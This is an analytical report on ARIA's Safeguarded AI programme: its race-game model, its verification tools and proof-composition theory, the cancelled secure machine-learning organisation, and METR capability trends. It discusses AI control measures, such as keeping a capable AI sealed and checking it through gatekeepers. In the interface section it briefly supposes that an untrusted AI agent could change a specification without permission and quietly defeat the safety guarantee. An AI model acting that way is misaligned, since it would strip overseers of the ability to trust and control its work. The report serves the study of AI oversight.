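Dalrymple placed three points on a chart of this game. A written description of the chart gives the years and percentages, although it rounds 16.9% to 20%. The last two columns below follow from the formulas in Appendix B.

| Point on the chart | Years needed | Value in the meantime | Total value (α) | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current perception | 30 | 3% | 0.23 | No level is enough |
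| Perception after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 0.54 | 87% |
| Reality after a successful programme | 10 | 16.9% | 0.66 | 57% |

At 30 years, both players prefer a race to mutual safety, so they have nothing to agree on. ARIA's programme was supposed to lower the perceived time to 13 years. That would have made mutual safety an equilibrium, but a fragile one, because each player would have needed to be 87% sure that the other would choose safety. If players are only 75% sure, the limit at 5% of value drops from 14 years to about 11.

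All of this concerns how long rivals would be willing to wait. T is an input to the model, so the model provides no evidence that the work would take 10, 13 or 30 years. Appendix B gives reasons for the discount rate and the 50% accident risk, but it doesn't list tasks or estimate staff, so a reader can't use it to check the 10-year figure. A successful programme might have convinced everyone that the safe route was short without reducing the time the work would take.

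The 10-year figure looks like Dalrymple's own judgement. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast interview from July 2026, he recalled estimating in 2022 that the open agency architecture would take 5 to 10 years, which meant finishing between 2027 and 2032. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, had told him that 30 to 60 years was more likely. The chart's "current perception" of 30 years is the low end of Leahy's range. The thesis doesn't give a starting date for its 10 years, which would end in 2034 if counted from 2024, or in 2037 if counted from the end of the programme.

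The longest wait that rivals would accept is also very sensitive to two of the inputs. The table shows this wait in years, assuming the safe route provides 5% of mainstream value in the meantime.

| Accident risk on the mainstream route | 1% discount rate | 4% | 5.33% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.3 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 23 | 5.7 | 4.3 | 2.4 |
| 50% | 74 | 19 | 14 | 7.7 |
| 75% | 155 | 39 | 30 | 16 |

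Dalrymple called the 50% accident risk "minimally confident", meaning that it has the smallest worst-case error if you know nothing about which outcome will occur. It is not an estimate based on evidence about AI. Using it is defensible for someone who knows nothing, but most governments and AI companies have an opinion, and many would put the risk much lower. At 20%, they would wait little more than four years. Even Dalrymple's most favourable point, with a 10-year wait and 16.9% of value along the way, depends on both players believing that the risk is at least 34%.

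The discount rate matters about as much. Advisor Perspectives' *Fed's Interest Rate Decision* (2026) put the federal funds target at 3.75% to 4% in late October 2026. At that rate, Dalrymple's rule would give a limit of about 19 or 20 years, up from 14 in early 2024, although no improvement in AI safety justified the increase. A company that expects its rivals to overtake it within a few years may act as if its discount rate were 10% or more, which would bring the limit below 8 years.

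Dalrymple's own sensitivity test used the most patient assumption, a discount rate of 1% for the distant future. With a 10-year wait, this makes mutual safety an equilibrium once the accident risk exceeds about 9%. Cooperation would be rational for players that patient, as the thesis says, but it gives no particular reason to expect such patience from companies in a race.

The model also leaves out how soon dangerous AI will arrive. In it, both routes start producing value immediately, and the accident risk is the same whether mainstream developers reach superhuman AI in 2 years or 20. Faster progress therefore has no effect on the 15-year limit, although it later led ARIA to change its plan.

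### The hoped-for international consensus

Besides the demonstration, Dalrymple's plan needed rivals to agree. Version 1.2 of the thesis proposed international collaboration through joint workshops, long research visits, working groups and the sharing of safety information. It focused particularly on countries exempt from ATAS, a British scheme for vetting foreign researchers in sensitive subjects. These include the United States, Japan and the members of the European Union, but not China. The security concerns were real, and a research funder could hardly have negotiated with the Chinese government, but the programme had no obvious way to reach the rival whose agreement mattered most to the United States.

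The political signs were already poor in February 2025, when governments met in Paris for an AI summit that was supposed to continue the safety discussions begun in Britain in 2023. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, concluded that the meeting had instead exposed deep divisions over how to govern AI.

In May 2026 ARIA dropped international consensus as a goal of the programme. Ammann wrote in the new thesis that timely consensus on a gatekeeper workflow had become less likely, and that the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient. Ammann did not explain this judgement in detail. Dalrymple had not mentioned diplomacy when ARIA interviewed him about the change of plan six months earlier.

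Dalrymple gave more detail in July, when he told The Cognitive Revolution that everything he had worked on from 2022 to 2025 had assumed that the countries and companies with enough computing power to be dangerous would agree to use AI safely. He no longer thought this politically feasible, mainly because of reports that China had a crash programme to replace the chip-making machines of the Dutch company ASML. Chinese leaders have reason to believe the programme might succeed, and Dalrymple thought this was enough to make a mutual slowdown unattractive to them, whether or not it does. He said that to keep dangerous superintelligence from being deployed, Safeguarded AI's technology "would need to have been ready now".

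Dalrymple also thought that the perceived risk had been falling since about 2024. His estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe had gone from above 70% in 2022 to under 5%. This differs from the accident risk in Appendix B because it includes other dangers, such as war, and takes existing precautions into account. As a rough guide, though, a player who puts the accident risk at 75% would wait 30 years for the safe route, and one who puts it at 5% would wait about ten months. If many decision-makers have changed their minds in the same way, the equilibrium would have disappeared even without China's chip programme. He thought that a major warning, clearly different from ordinary misuse, could still reverse this, but he considered it unlikely.

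The hoped-for scientific agreement has come somewhat closer than the political one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) lists specification and verification among its priorities, alongside evaluations, risk analysis and other work. But agreeing that a subject deserves research is far from agreeing to use powerful AI only with quantitative guarantees.

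Diplomacy in the autumn of 2026 mostly supported Ammann's judgement. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), he gave no details, while the Chinese account said that AI should remain "always under human control". That month, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (November 2026) that neither the United States nor China had signed, and that the text set no common limits on risk. A gatekeeper agreement would need such limits first, because without them a verifier has no threshold to check.

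Narrower agreements may still be possible. Dalrymple saw no strategic obstacle to a deal in which the United States and China both restrict their most capable models to vetted organisations, since each could still compete in military and economic uses. The guardrails that Trump mentioned could conceivably develop into a similar deal. Such a deal would reduce misuse but would not require anyone to prove that an AI system is safe.

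## The tools: modelling language, proof checker and interface

Building a gatekeeper requires a language for writing world models and safety specifications, software that stores the models and checks proofs about them, and an interface for reading and correcting them. In the 2024 plan, the original TA1, Scaffolding, covered all of this and also funded research on how society should set acceptable risks. Dalrymple opened the theory call in April 2024, and two more calls followed within ten months.

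| Part | Call opened | Planned money | Planned awards | Planned period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 11 April 2024 | Up to £3.5m, then £1.9m | 10–16 at first | To September 2025, then to September 2026 |
| Sociotechnical integration | 15 October 2024 | £3.4m, then £1m | 2–6 at first | March 2025 to about September 2026, then a later second phase |
| Backend | 11 February 2025 | £14.2m, shared with the interface | 3–6 across both | June 2025 to about September 2027 |
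| Human interface | 11 February 2025 | See backend | See backend | June 2025 to about December 2027 |

If ARIA spent the full budget of every call, this work would cost £24m. The £18m that ARIA moved from the cancelled machine-learning area could raise that to about £42m, most of the programme's £59m.

### A common language for models

Good modelling languages already exist for many kinds of system. Power engineers describe voltages with differential equations, logistics planners use Petri nets (diagrams of tokens moving between places), and reliability engineers use Markov chains for equipment that fails at random. Each language has its own software and methods of proof, so engineers can't simply combine a result about a transformer in one language with a result about a delivery schedule in another. Yet a single accident on a grid may start with the weather, spread through the equipment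 and end with a bad decision in the control room.

Dalrymple asked the theory groups to define one or more languages in which different kinds of model could be parts of a single world model. He listed more than twenty kinds that he hoped to cover, and said the language should represent "many, if not all" of them. It also had to combine known probabilities with sets of possibilities, and to allow for processes that may never produce a result.

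The models had to fit together in several ways. A grid may switch between normal and emergency operation, with different equations for each. Two regional grids run side by side, but their models must use the same value for the power flowing through the line that joins them. A weather forecast supplies the input to a controller. Dalrymple also wanted the language to handle a neural network with 100 million parameters without treating it as a black box, and to accept at least two kinds of proof certificate.

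Another requirement was that a small change to a component should need only a small change to the proof. Engineers alter a real grid all the time, and if every new substation meant starting the proof again, the certificate would usually be out of date.

Dalrymple compared the ambition to Edgar Codd's relational model of 1970, the theory behind the SQL language that most business databases use. The comparison is fair in scale but not reassuring for a short programme, since the first commercial SQL database appeared only in 1979. Dalrymple also told applicants that he cared more about how briefly the language could describe a system than about how much computation it would take to analyse that system. This priority was sensible for theorists, but it left much of the problem of speed to the people who would build the software.

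### Who ARIA funded

ARIA lists 22 theory projects, 15 active and 7 closed, which is more than the 10 to 16 in the original plan. The first round may still have stayed within that limit, because Dalrymple had intended to invite new applicants to the second phase, and the list doesn't show when each project started. ARIA doesn't say whether the closed projects finished their work or failed to win a second phase.

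About a third of the titles refer to category theory or its diagrams. Category theory is a branch of mathematics that studies how structures relate and combine, and ARIA was betting that it could supply the common language. Other groups work on methods closer to existing verification tools, such as certificates for systems with random behaviour. Vanessa Kosoy, who helped develop infra-Bayesianism, led one of the closed projects, on the mathematical theory of learning.

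Dalrymple wanted each group of applicants to take one subproblem that might turn out to be essential, state in advance what would count as solving it, and discuss any change of direction with him. He planned to survey all the researchers confidentially twice a year about whether they were using one another's results. He thought part of the problem was that mathematical modelling was divided among groups that didn't know each other's concepts.

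This is a good way to explore, but somebody eventually has to choose between the approaches. Dalrymple planned to pick one lead author at the end of the first phase. During the second phase, that person would write a single, roughly dissertation-length definition of the languages.

### How the date for the language moved

The 2023 roadmap listed the "meta ontology theory" among several early research projects, with a best-case date of the third quarter of that year. A year later the same task had a budget of up to £5.4m and a timetable of about two years. Under the April 2024 call, ARIA would decide on the second phase in March 2025, and the lead author would deliver the definition by the end of that phase, in September 2026.

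In May 2026, four months before that date, Ammann still described the aim of the theory work as "to determine a meta-ontology". She placed it among the programme's "long-horizon technical bets". The target had also grown in some respects. Ammann wanted the language to handle systems whose state, such as the temperature at every point in a room, can't be captured by any finite list of numbers. She also wanted it to come with a library of results about combining models.

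No published definition had been found by late 2026. ARIA still calls it "the intended output" in its list of theory projects, which uses the technical-area names introduced that May. A draft may well exist inside the programme, and a delay of a few months would be normal for research of this kind. The 2024 estimate deserves more weight than the 2023 one, though, because Dalrymple had funding and a specific plan for spending it by then. Even if the definition appears soon, the work will have taken over three years longer than the roadmap's best case.

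### Combining proofs about separate parts

The theory groups have produced results that such a language could use. *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (Capucci and Myers, 2026) presents rules for combining proofs about components into a proof about the system they form. Both researchers lead projects on ARIA's list, and the paper gives an ARIA grant number for each of them.

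Their rules address the number of states a verifier must consider. Ten components with 100 possible states each have 100¹⁰ possible combinations of states, or a hundred billion billion. A verifier that can treat the components separately has only 1,000 states to consider, plus the connections between components.

No component is safe under all conditions, so its proof has to assume something about what the rest of the system will do to it. In the simplest version, a component in state s receives an input i, moves to a new state u(s, i) and produces an output v(s). Engineers write down a condition φ for safe states, a condition α for acceptable inputs and a condition γ for outputs. They then prove two statements:

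- φ(s) and α(i) imply φ(u(s, i)), so a safe component that receives an acceptable input stays safe;
- φ(s) implies γ(v(s)), so a safe component produces only the outputs its engineers have guaranteed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a solar farm charges a battery. One proof guarantees that the farm never sends more than 5 megawatts. Another shows that the battery won't overheat if it receives at most 6. The guarantee is stronger than the assumption, so the two can be connected without redoing either proof. If the battery is later replaced with one that can take only 4 megawatts, the check on the connection fails, and the engineers know where the problem is.

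The method also works when components form a loop, for example when the farm's controller responds to how full the battery is. It is sound even though each component's safety depends on the other's, because a component's output depends only on its present state. If both components are safe now, both outputs are acceptable, so both components will be safe at the next step.

Capucci and Myers extended this to systems that change continuously, using Lyapunov functions. A Lyapunov function gives each state a number, rather like an energy, that falls as the system returns to normal. As a simplified example, let x be how far a grid's frequency is from normal and d a disturbance, and suppose that

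dx/dt = −x + d

in suitable units. Take V = x² as the Lyapunov function. Its rate of change is 2x(−x + d). If the disturbance never exceeds 0.1 in either direction, this rate can't be positive when x reaches 0.1 or −0.1, so a frequency that starts within those limits stays within them. The limit on d is the assumption, the limit on x is the guarantee, and the proof for a neighbouring component can rely on that guarantee.

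A third rule lets engineers prove a property of a simplified model and transfer it to the detailed model, provided that the simplified model correctly simulates the detailed one. Dalrymple had asked for this in the theory call.

The paper makes real progress on the requirement that models should combine. Capucci and Myers thank Mirco Giacobbe and David Corfield, who lead two other theory projects, which suggests that the theorists are working together. The paper is still far from a working tool. It concentrates on the abstract algebra and leaves practical implementations for later. Someone also has to find a Lyapunov function for each component, which can be very hard when the component is a large neural network.

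The simple rules above also give a yes-or-no answer, whereas a gatekeeper's specification limits a probability. The crudest way to combine probabilities is to add them. With that method, keeping the chance of failure of a 1,000-component system below 1 in 10,000 would require a bound of 1 in 10 million on each component's chance of failure.

### The backend

In April 2024 Dalrymple expected to invite software developers to apply later that year. ARIA opened the call for software proposals on 11 February 2025, before it asked for machine-learning proposals, and closed it on 9 April.

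The backend had to wait for the theory because developers need to know a language's rules before they can build a proof checker for it, although they can build storage, encryption and version control without them. Dalrymple therefore made the backend teams' first task a detailed requirements document, written with the theorists. After 12 months, in about June 2026, ARIA would judge the teams mainly on how well they had defined the requirements, and decide whether they should go on to write the software.

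The planned schedule was tight. ARIA would review the requirements about three months before the theorists were due to deliver the language's definition, so the developers had to specify software for a language that was still changing. If the definition arrived in September 2026, the developers would have about a year to implement it before the backend projects ended. They could start with the parts of the language that were already stable, and Dalrymple had warned applicants that some requirements would emerge only during the work. But a long delay to the definition would leave them much less time to build and test the checker.

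The developers also lost one group of intended users, the machine-learning teams, when ARIA cancelled that area about five months after the backend work was due to begin. Dalrymple had planned to measure the developers' success partly by what those teams needed to train verifiable controllers. In ARIA's interview announcing the change, Dalrymple widened the toolkit's scope from the control of physical systems to include software and hardware verification, groups of AI agents that people can audit, and "more informal knowledge". The extra £18m should help, but the developers also have considerably more to do.

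Ammann now wants a backend built mainly for AI agents. Many agents would work on their own copies of a world model at once, and the system would merge their changes according to what the models mean. If one agent raises the power allowed through a cable and another replaces the cable with a thinner one, ordinary version control, which compares text, may accept both edits. The planned backend would reject the combination and identify the safety limit it breaks. It could also refuse to store a claim without a valid proof, so that everyone could rely on what was already in the database.

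The checker has to stay simple and small enough for people to trust, which may conflict with making it fast. Dalrymple's backend call listed at least six forms of proof or certificate, and Ammann wants fast checking in parallel. Developers might keep the checker both small and fast by translating every certificate into one simple form. Otherwise, people would have to trust a much larger program.

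### Geolog

The most visible attempt at such a backend is geolog. *An introduction to the geolog project* (Lynch, 2026) describes it as a project with "ambitious goals" and "some controversial theses", developed by several researchers within the ARIA programme.

Geolog's name comes from geometric logic, in which each rule requires certain things to exist or be true whenever certain facts hold. For example, an engineer could enter the rule that every power line has a circuit breaker at each end, then add a line with only one breaker. A standard method called the chase would apply the rule and add a placeholder for the missing breaker. The engineer could then supply the real breaker or correct the model. Such rules are well suited to keeping a large shared model consistent.

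The software company Obsidian Systems hosts a public copy of an early prototype of *Geolog*, a language and runtime for formal specifications. According to its introduction, Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote both the introduction and essentially the whole project. Unsigned notes in the same copy describe a research and teaching tool with toy examples, no transactions and no storage at scale, and call it unsuitable for production. Proofs in Lean, an established proof-checking language, were still "in progress".

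The main project may have moved well beyond this copy, so the notes are weak evidence about its state in late 2026. Using AI to write a prototype is reasonable, and much faster than waiting for a professional team. The finished checker would need more care, since it is the one part of the system where mistakes by AI agents must not go unnoticed. People would have to audit it or prove it correct by other means.

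### The interface

If AI agents write most of the models and proofs, people will spend their time deciding whether the specifications describe what they want. Dalrymple asked interface teams to help experts write and correct world models, show them cases where a proof failed, and warn operators when a running system no longer matched its model. He planned to judge the teams by user reviews from researchers across the programme. That would encourage useful tools, but those researchers are much more mathematical than the grid engineers and regulators who would eventually need the tools.

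Ink & Switch, an independent research lab known for collaborative software, is one of the teams and has a 30-month project. *Introducing GAIOS*, the lab's first public update on the work, published after September 2025, presents GAIOS as a shared platform on which the programme's other teams can connect their modelling and simulation tools.

By then the lab had added access control to GAIOS, so that the system checked permissions whenever someone requested a document over the network. It had also prototyped a menu for inviting collaborators and withdrawing their access. The lab had not yet finished encryption between users or a way to reject edits dated before their author lost access. Servers sometimes timed out under heavy load, and the lab was finishing a new synchronisation method to fix this.

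These are ordinary problems for collaborative software, but they matter more when some of the collaborators are AI agents that nobody fully trusts. An agent that could change the specification without permission could undermine the safety guarantee without breaking the proof. Ink & Switch had demonstrated a foundation for sharing models, but it was still several steps short of a tool that would let an engineer inspect a safety guarantee. The lab planned to release the source code during the following year.

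In *Collaboration infrastructure for safeguarding AI*, an appeal for working capital on the charitable funding site Manifund, Ink & Switch wrote of the programme's goals that "failure to achieve all of them is the likely outcome". It expected to deliver useful open-source components either way, including GAIOS, its contribution to geolog, and Clearcut, a set of collaboration tools for the programme's mathematicians.

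ARIA required all the tools to be open source with a hoped-for agreement between rival countries in mind. To accept proofs about each other's AI systems, each country would need to be able to inspect and run the checker itself. ARIA no longer expects such an agreement soon, but the open licences would still help a company or regulator that needs to check proofs about someone else's AI system.

### Deciding how much risk to accept

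The fourth part of the original TA1 concerns how to set the maximum acceptable risk in the specification. A verifier can show that the chance of harm is below 1 in 10,000, but people have to decide whether that risk is acceptable. In the sociotechnical call, Dalrymple invited economists, lawyers, political scientists and others to work on how people should make that decision. He allowed for up to six teams, two more than in version 1.2 of the thesis.

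One of the suggested topics was the societal risk curve, which regulators already use in nuclear power and aviation. It sets a maximum frequency for accidents of each size. A society might tolerate an accident that kills ten or more people once in 1,000 years, but one that kills 1,000 or more only once in a million years. The sample specification in the 2024 thesis can't make this distinction, because it counts harm to one person the same as harm to a whole city.

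Other topics included bargaining methods for stakeholders who can't agree, carried over from the open agency architecture, and ways to share the gains if verified AI replaces human work. Dalrymple mentioned insurance for particular occupations as one possibility. He also wanted rules to make the organisations building these systems take the risks to everyone else seriously.

Cancelling the machine-learning area affected this work more than its small budget would suggest. Dalrymple had named four kinds of useful output, and his example users for two of them were in that area. Mathematical theories of safety were to provide targets for training AI systems, and the planned machine-learning organisation was to write new decision-making procedures into its bylaws. Other AI companies could still use the research, but ARIA can't require them to.

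The first phase was due to end in about September 2026. Dalrymple expected a call for the £1m second phase around the end of that year, when researchers could start to evaluate how the new systems affected society. In May 2026 Ammann described the tooling area as fully funded and its sociotechnical call as closed, and did not mention a second one. ARIA may have dropped the second phase or included its money in other awards. No gatekeeper was in use, so researchers had much less to evaluate than Dalrymple had planned for.

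## The machine-learning organisation that was planned and cancelled

ARIA's modelling tools needed AI systems that could use them to write models and proofs. The original TA2, Machine Learning, was supposed to develop those systems. ARIA planned to give £18m, about 30% of the Safeguarded AI budget, to a single organisation that would start work in early 2026. ARIA cancelled the competition for this funding in late 2025, before choosing a winner, because Dalrymple expected general AI models to acquire many of the same abilities anyway.

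### The four abilities

Dalrymple divided the work into four objectives and told applicants not to tackle them separately or in sequence, since each depended on the others.

The world-modelling systems would help experts describe the setting in which a controller would work. For a power grid, they might read line capacities from spreadsheets and engineering drawings, detect conflicting records of a transformer, and propose a correction. The experts could then question the proposal in a discussion thread. Dalrymple also wanted systems that could guess a mathematical model from data alone, and aimed for Levels 2 to 4 on the scale for world models.

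Coherent reasoning means drawing consistent conclusions from the world model. Suppose an AI system puts the chance that a storm brings down line A at 5%, and the chance that it brings down both A and B at 8%. These figures can't both be right, and a safety estimate based on them couldn't be trusted. Exact calculation avoids such contradictions but can take far too long on a large model. Dalrymple suggested training a neural network to estimate the result of the long calculation. Alternatively, developers could keep an exact search algorithm and use a network to choose which possibilities to try first, which would affect how long the search takes but not whether its answer is correct.

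The safety-verification systems would use this reasoning to search for the worst case among the possibilities the world model left open, then estimate or prove a limit on the chance of harm.

Policy training would produce the controllers. During training, the verifier could remove unsafe actions before the controller tried them, so that the controller spent no time learning to use them. The verifier could also report specific failures. If it found that a controller would overload a line on a cold evening with two power stations out of service, the developers could add that case to the training data.

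### Why ARIA wanted a secure non-profit

A method for making AI systems provably follow a specification works just as well when the specification is harmful. Dalrymple told applicants that the results could be seriously misused, and that the organisation would need strict rules about what to publish, license or release. The plan also relied on a highly capable AI system that would be unsafe to deploy directly, so the organisation would keep it in a sealed environment and let out only the controllers and proof certificates it produced.

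Secrecy therefore extended to the research. In its *TA2 — Request for Expressions of Interest*, published before the call for proposals, ARIA wanted serious measures against leaks of model weights and even of most concrete algorithmic ideas. It expected the organisation to protect most of its patentable inventions as trade secrets, but the modelling tools had to be open source.

ARIA excluded for-profit companies and universities from hosting the work directly because it didn't expect them to meet its standards of governance and security. An AI company, an infrastructure company or a university could still set up an affiliated non-profit with its own board and legal structure. The board's sole mission would be to ensure that decisions about releasing the technology served humanity at large. The organisation had to be in the UK, with most of its research and spending there, partly because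 ARIA requires its funding to clearly benefit the country.

Applicants had to choose a legal form that would protect the mission from later restructuring, plan for world-class cybersecurity, and show that they could recruit leading machine-learning researchers. They also needed conditional promises of at least £3.6m from other funders. In the final application, Dalrymple allowed up to 10 pages for the technical questions and up to 40 for the organisational ones. These requirements would have suited an institution meant to last for decades, but this one had guaranteed funding for two years and would have spent part of that time hiring.

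### The timetable

The competition had two phases. In the first, ARIA would pay up to five teams a total of £1m to write full proposals over three and a half months, with the equivalent of one or two full-time people per team. The second phase was the £18m award.

| Step | Planned date |
|---|---|
| First-phase call opens | 2 April 2025 |
| First-phase applications close | 30 April 2025 |
| ARIA notifies the chosen teams | 30 May 2025 |
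| Second-phase call opens | 25 June 2025 |
| Second-phase applications close | 1 October 2025 |
| ARIA notifies applicants | 17 November 2025, with final selection expected in December |
| Funded research | Early 2026 to the end of 2027 |

A team could enter the second phase without having won money in the first. Teams that missed the April deadline had until 17 August to send a shorter proposal and, if it was good enough, could discuss their ideas with the programme's staff.

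Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in deep learning, was the programme's Scientific Director. He and Dalrymple offered each first-phase team at least two meetings of about 90 minutes.

The machine-learning organisation would have depended heavily on the programme's other teams. It would have had to approve the requirements for the backend and interface in May 2026, within months of starting. Even if the theorists and developers had kept to their schedules, it would have had the finished modelling language for about 15 months and the finished software for about four. It could have started with prototypes and existing proof languages, but four months is very little time to train controllers on a new platform and correct any problems.

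The developers were then going to hand their code to the machine-learning organisation for maintenance. By cancelling the award, ARIA also lost the planned maintainer of its tools, which helps explain why Ammann still listed maintenance as an open question in 2026.

### The teams that received money

ARIA's announcements do not include the exact number of teams or their names. In June 2025 Dalrymple wrote that ARIA had funded "a handful of teams", and ARIA's archive of old calls still gives the number only as "up to 5".

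Judging by the length of their awards, the Manufacturing Technology Centre, a British industrial research organisation, and a company called Recursive Safeguarding were very probably first-phase teams. ARIA's *Procurement Pipeline* (2025) lists three-month Safeguarded AI awards of £99,975 to the Centre and £106,750 to Recursive Safeguarding, signed on 10 and 18 July 2025. It doesn't list the awards' technical area, but every other Safeguarded AI award ARIA signed that quarter ran for at least 15 months. If the two teams started when they signed, they had only 11 or 12 weeks before the October deadline.

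Earlier records may include others, because ARIA had planned to sign the first-phase agreements by the end of June. ARIA also paid £25,594 in September to Connor Leahy's company, Conjecture. That could have been for a first-phase proposal, but the payment is weak evidence because ARIA labels nearly all its research payments the same way. If five teams received awards about the size of the two in July, the first phase cost a little over £500,000.

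### The cancellation

ARIA explained the cancellation in an interview with Dalrymple on 28 November 2025. He had told Ammann and ARIA's chief technology officer that the programme would more likely than not select nobody for the £18m. The technology officer asked whether they could simply stop. Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did ARIA's chief executive.

ARIA probably made the decision several weeks before the interview. Dalrymple said it had not occurred to him that ARIA could abandon the selection "so close to applications closing", which suggests a date around 1 October. It is unclear whether anyone had read a full proposal by then.

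Dalrymple's stated reason for expecting to choose nobody was that a dedicated machine-learning team had become much less valuable, because many of the abilities it was meant to develop would "come online soon by default". He did not attribute the decision to weak applicants, though the requirements were demanding enough to exclude good research teams. ARIA had also said from the start that it might fund none of the applicants.

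He had seen this possibility earlier. Applicants to the April 2025 call were asked to explain how they would use AI to speed up their own research, and to predict how their results would improve over the two years, taking into account the progress that general AI would make without them. A team that answered honestly might have struggled to show that its own contribution was worth £18m.

Rapid progress also weakened the case for secrecy. ARIA later said that this progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk dual-use AI (AI with both beneficial and harmful uses) might not be made openly available. ARIA gave this as a reason for dropping a planned call for industrial applications, but the same reasoning applies here. Hiding a method in a secure laboratory protects much less if the public can soon use general models to reproduce it. But publicly available models would not come with the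 independent board that ARIA had wanted to decide how people could use such methods.

### How far AI progress exceeded expectations

Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had also exceeded expectations. He was relying on a trend across four or five models.

METR measures progress with a "time horizon". It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI model. It then fits a curve of how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

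In March 2025, just before the first-phase call opened, METR estimated the time horizon of leading models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes. It had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, although METR thought progress might have accelerated in 2024. At seven months per doubling, the best models would have reached about 1 hour 50 minutes by November 2025 and 6 hours by November 2026.

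AI models did much better. In episode 47 of the podcast AXRP (2026), with the METR researcher David Rein, the time horizon given for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 4 hours 50 minutes. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reported that public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

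The comparison between 50 minutes and 27 hours is not exact because METR changed the tasks. Most of the tasks behind its original estimates took people 8 hours or less, so it had to build longer ones, as METR (2026) explained in its February progress report. When METR (2026) revised the set that January, its estimates for the same models changed, rising by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 and falling by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4. The doubling time since 2024 dropped from 109 days to 89. These corrections are large, but too small to explain the whole difference. Even if the 27-hour figure were double what it should be, the best models would still be at more than twice the 6 hours that the old trend implied.

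The change in speed mattered for a two-year project. Between the start of 2026 and the end of 2027, the time horizon of general models would grow about 11-fold at seven months per doubling, but about 100-fold at 3.6 months. A new organisation could easily have spent its first year improving a frontier model, then found that the next general release did the job better.

It is harder to say how wrong Dalrymple himself was, because he doesn't appear to have published a forecast of METR's figures. The seven-month trend is only a substitute for what he expected.

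His public statements became more urgent after the cancellation. In 2024 he was looking 3 to 10 years ahead, but by November 2025 he said that society had less time before AI changed it and that the programme had to make an impact sooner. He then told The Guardian that the world might not have time to prepare for the risks of advanced AI. Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026), a report on the interview from 5 January, includes his warning that people could be outcompeted in the areas they need to control to remain in charge of their civilisation. He also predicted that AI would be able to automate a full day of research and development work by late 2026.

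That prediction came true for much software work, possibly well before late 2026. If a day means eight hours of human work and a 50% success rate is enough, the length of task a model can complete would grow from 4 hours 50 minutes to 8 hours in under three months at METR's doubling time. Dalrymple may have had a stricter standard in mind, such as work that nobody needs to check.

### Whether general models acquired the four abilities

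METR's results support Dalrymple's view of how fast AI was improving, but they are weaker evidence that general models would acquire the particular abilities ARIA had planned to fund. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical essay, points out that METR had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that then mattered most, and that most of these involved cybersecurity or machine-learning engineering. AI companies train their models specifically for such work, so the trend might not extend to other kinds of work. METR has since added harder tasks, but the objection still partly holds, because a coding test doesn't measure whether a model can describe a power grid correctly.

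Dalrymple's expectation held up best in proof search. By late 2026, general models were producing large computer-checked proofs. For example, Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (November 2026) described how dozens of AI agents had written a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. This ability covers a large part, but not all, of the safety-verification objective. A gatekeeper needs a bound on the probability that a neural network controlling a physical system will hurt someone, and no general model had publicly proved such a bound for a real grid. Even for ordinary software, ARIA said that the ability to check code had not kept up with the speed at which AI agents write it.

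World-modelling is much less certain. Language models could more or less write PRISM by about the start of 2025, so they had some ability to translate between English and formal languages before ARIA opened its call. But a world model can be valid PRISM and still give the wrong capacity for a power line, and the proof checker would not detect the error.

This is also why a 50% success rate means different things for the two tasks. An AI system that finds a proof half the time is very useful, because the checker rejects its failures and it can try again. If the attempts were independent, ten in a row would all fail about once in a thousand times. But if an AI system gets a grid model right half the time, human experts have to work out which models are right.

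Suppose a model has a 50% time horizon of 27 hours and its odds of success halve whenever task length doubles. It would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under 7 hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes. The rate is invented, but it shows how much the required reliability can matter. METR's published curves can't settle how reliable real models are. METR (2026) notes that it fits each curve with only two parameters, so better performance on very long tasks can lower the estimate of the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. In November 2026, METR reported that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, which is encouraging for world-modelling but doesn't test it directly.

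There is even less evidence about coherent reasoning. A general model can write a program that calculates probabilities exactly, which would prevent the contradiction about the storm and the two power lines. But Dalrymple wanted reliable answers from world models too large for exact calculation, and no public result by late 2026 showed that general models could provide such answers.

Policy training differs from the rest because somebody has to carry out a project. AI agents good at machine-learning engineering could probably write much of the training code, but they would still need a model of the grid, a safety specification, computing power and an operator willing to test the result. AI companies might provide none of these unless they saw a market for controllers with guarantees. Dalrymple's argument works well for abilities that AI companies want for their own reasons, such as coding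 and mathematics, but less well for a product that mainly ARIA wanted.

The cancellation was still probably the right decision. A secure institution with two years of funding would have struggled to stay ahead of general models in proof search, and it would have received the finished tools only near the end. But ARIA could have kept one inexpensive part of the plan. Applicants had to propose a numerical measure for each of the four abilities and record how well off-the-shelf AI tools performed on it. A small team could have repeated those tests every few months, so that by the end of 2026 ARIA would have known which abilities off-the-shelf tools already had and which it still needed to fund.

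## The industrial applications that stopped after their first phase

A gatekeeper also needs an organisation willing to rely on it. The goal of the original TA3, Applications, was to find such organisations, learn what they needed, and have one of them run a verified AI system in production. ARIA funded nine teams for a first phase of about 15 months. In early 2026 it cancelled the second phase, in which a few teams would have built the systems.

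### What the call asked for

In the August 2024 call for proposals, Dalrymple set out to show that guaranteed safe AI could create economic value that mainstream AI would not. He hoped for a scientific consensus on the value of the safe approach, among other points. The call set a "stretch goal" of having an operator use the technology in production by 2028.

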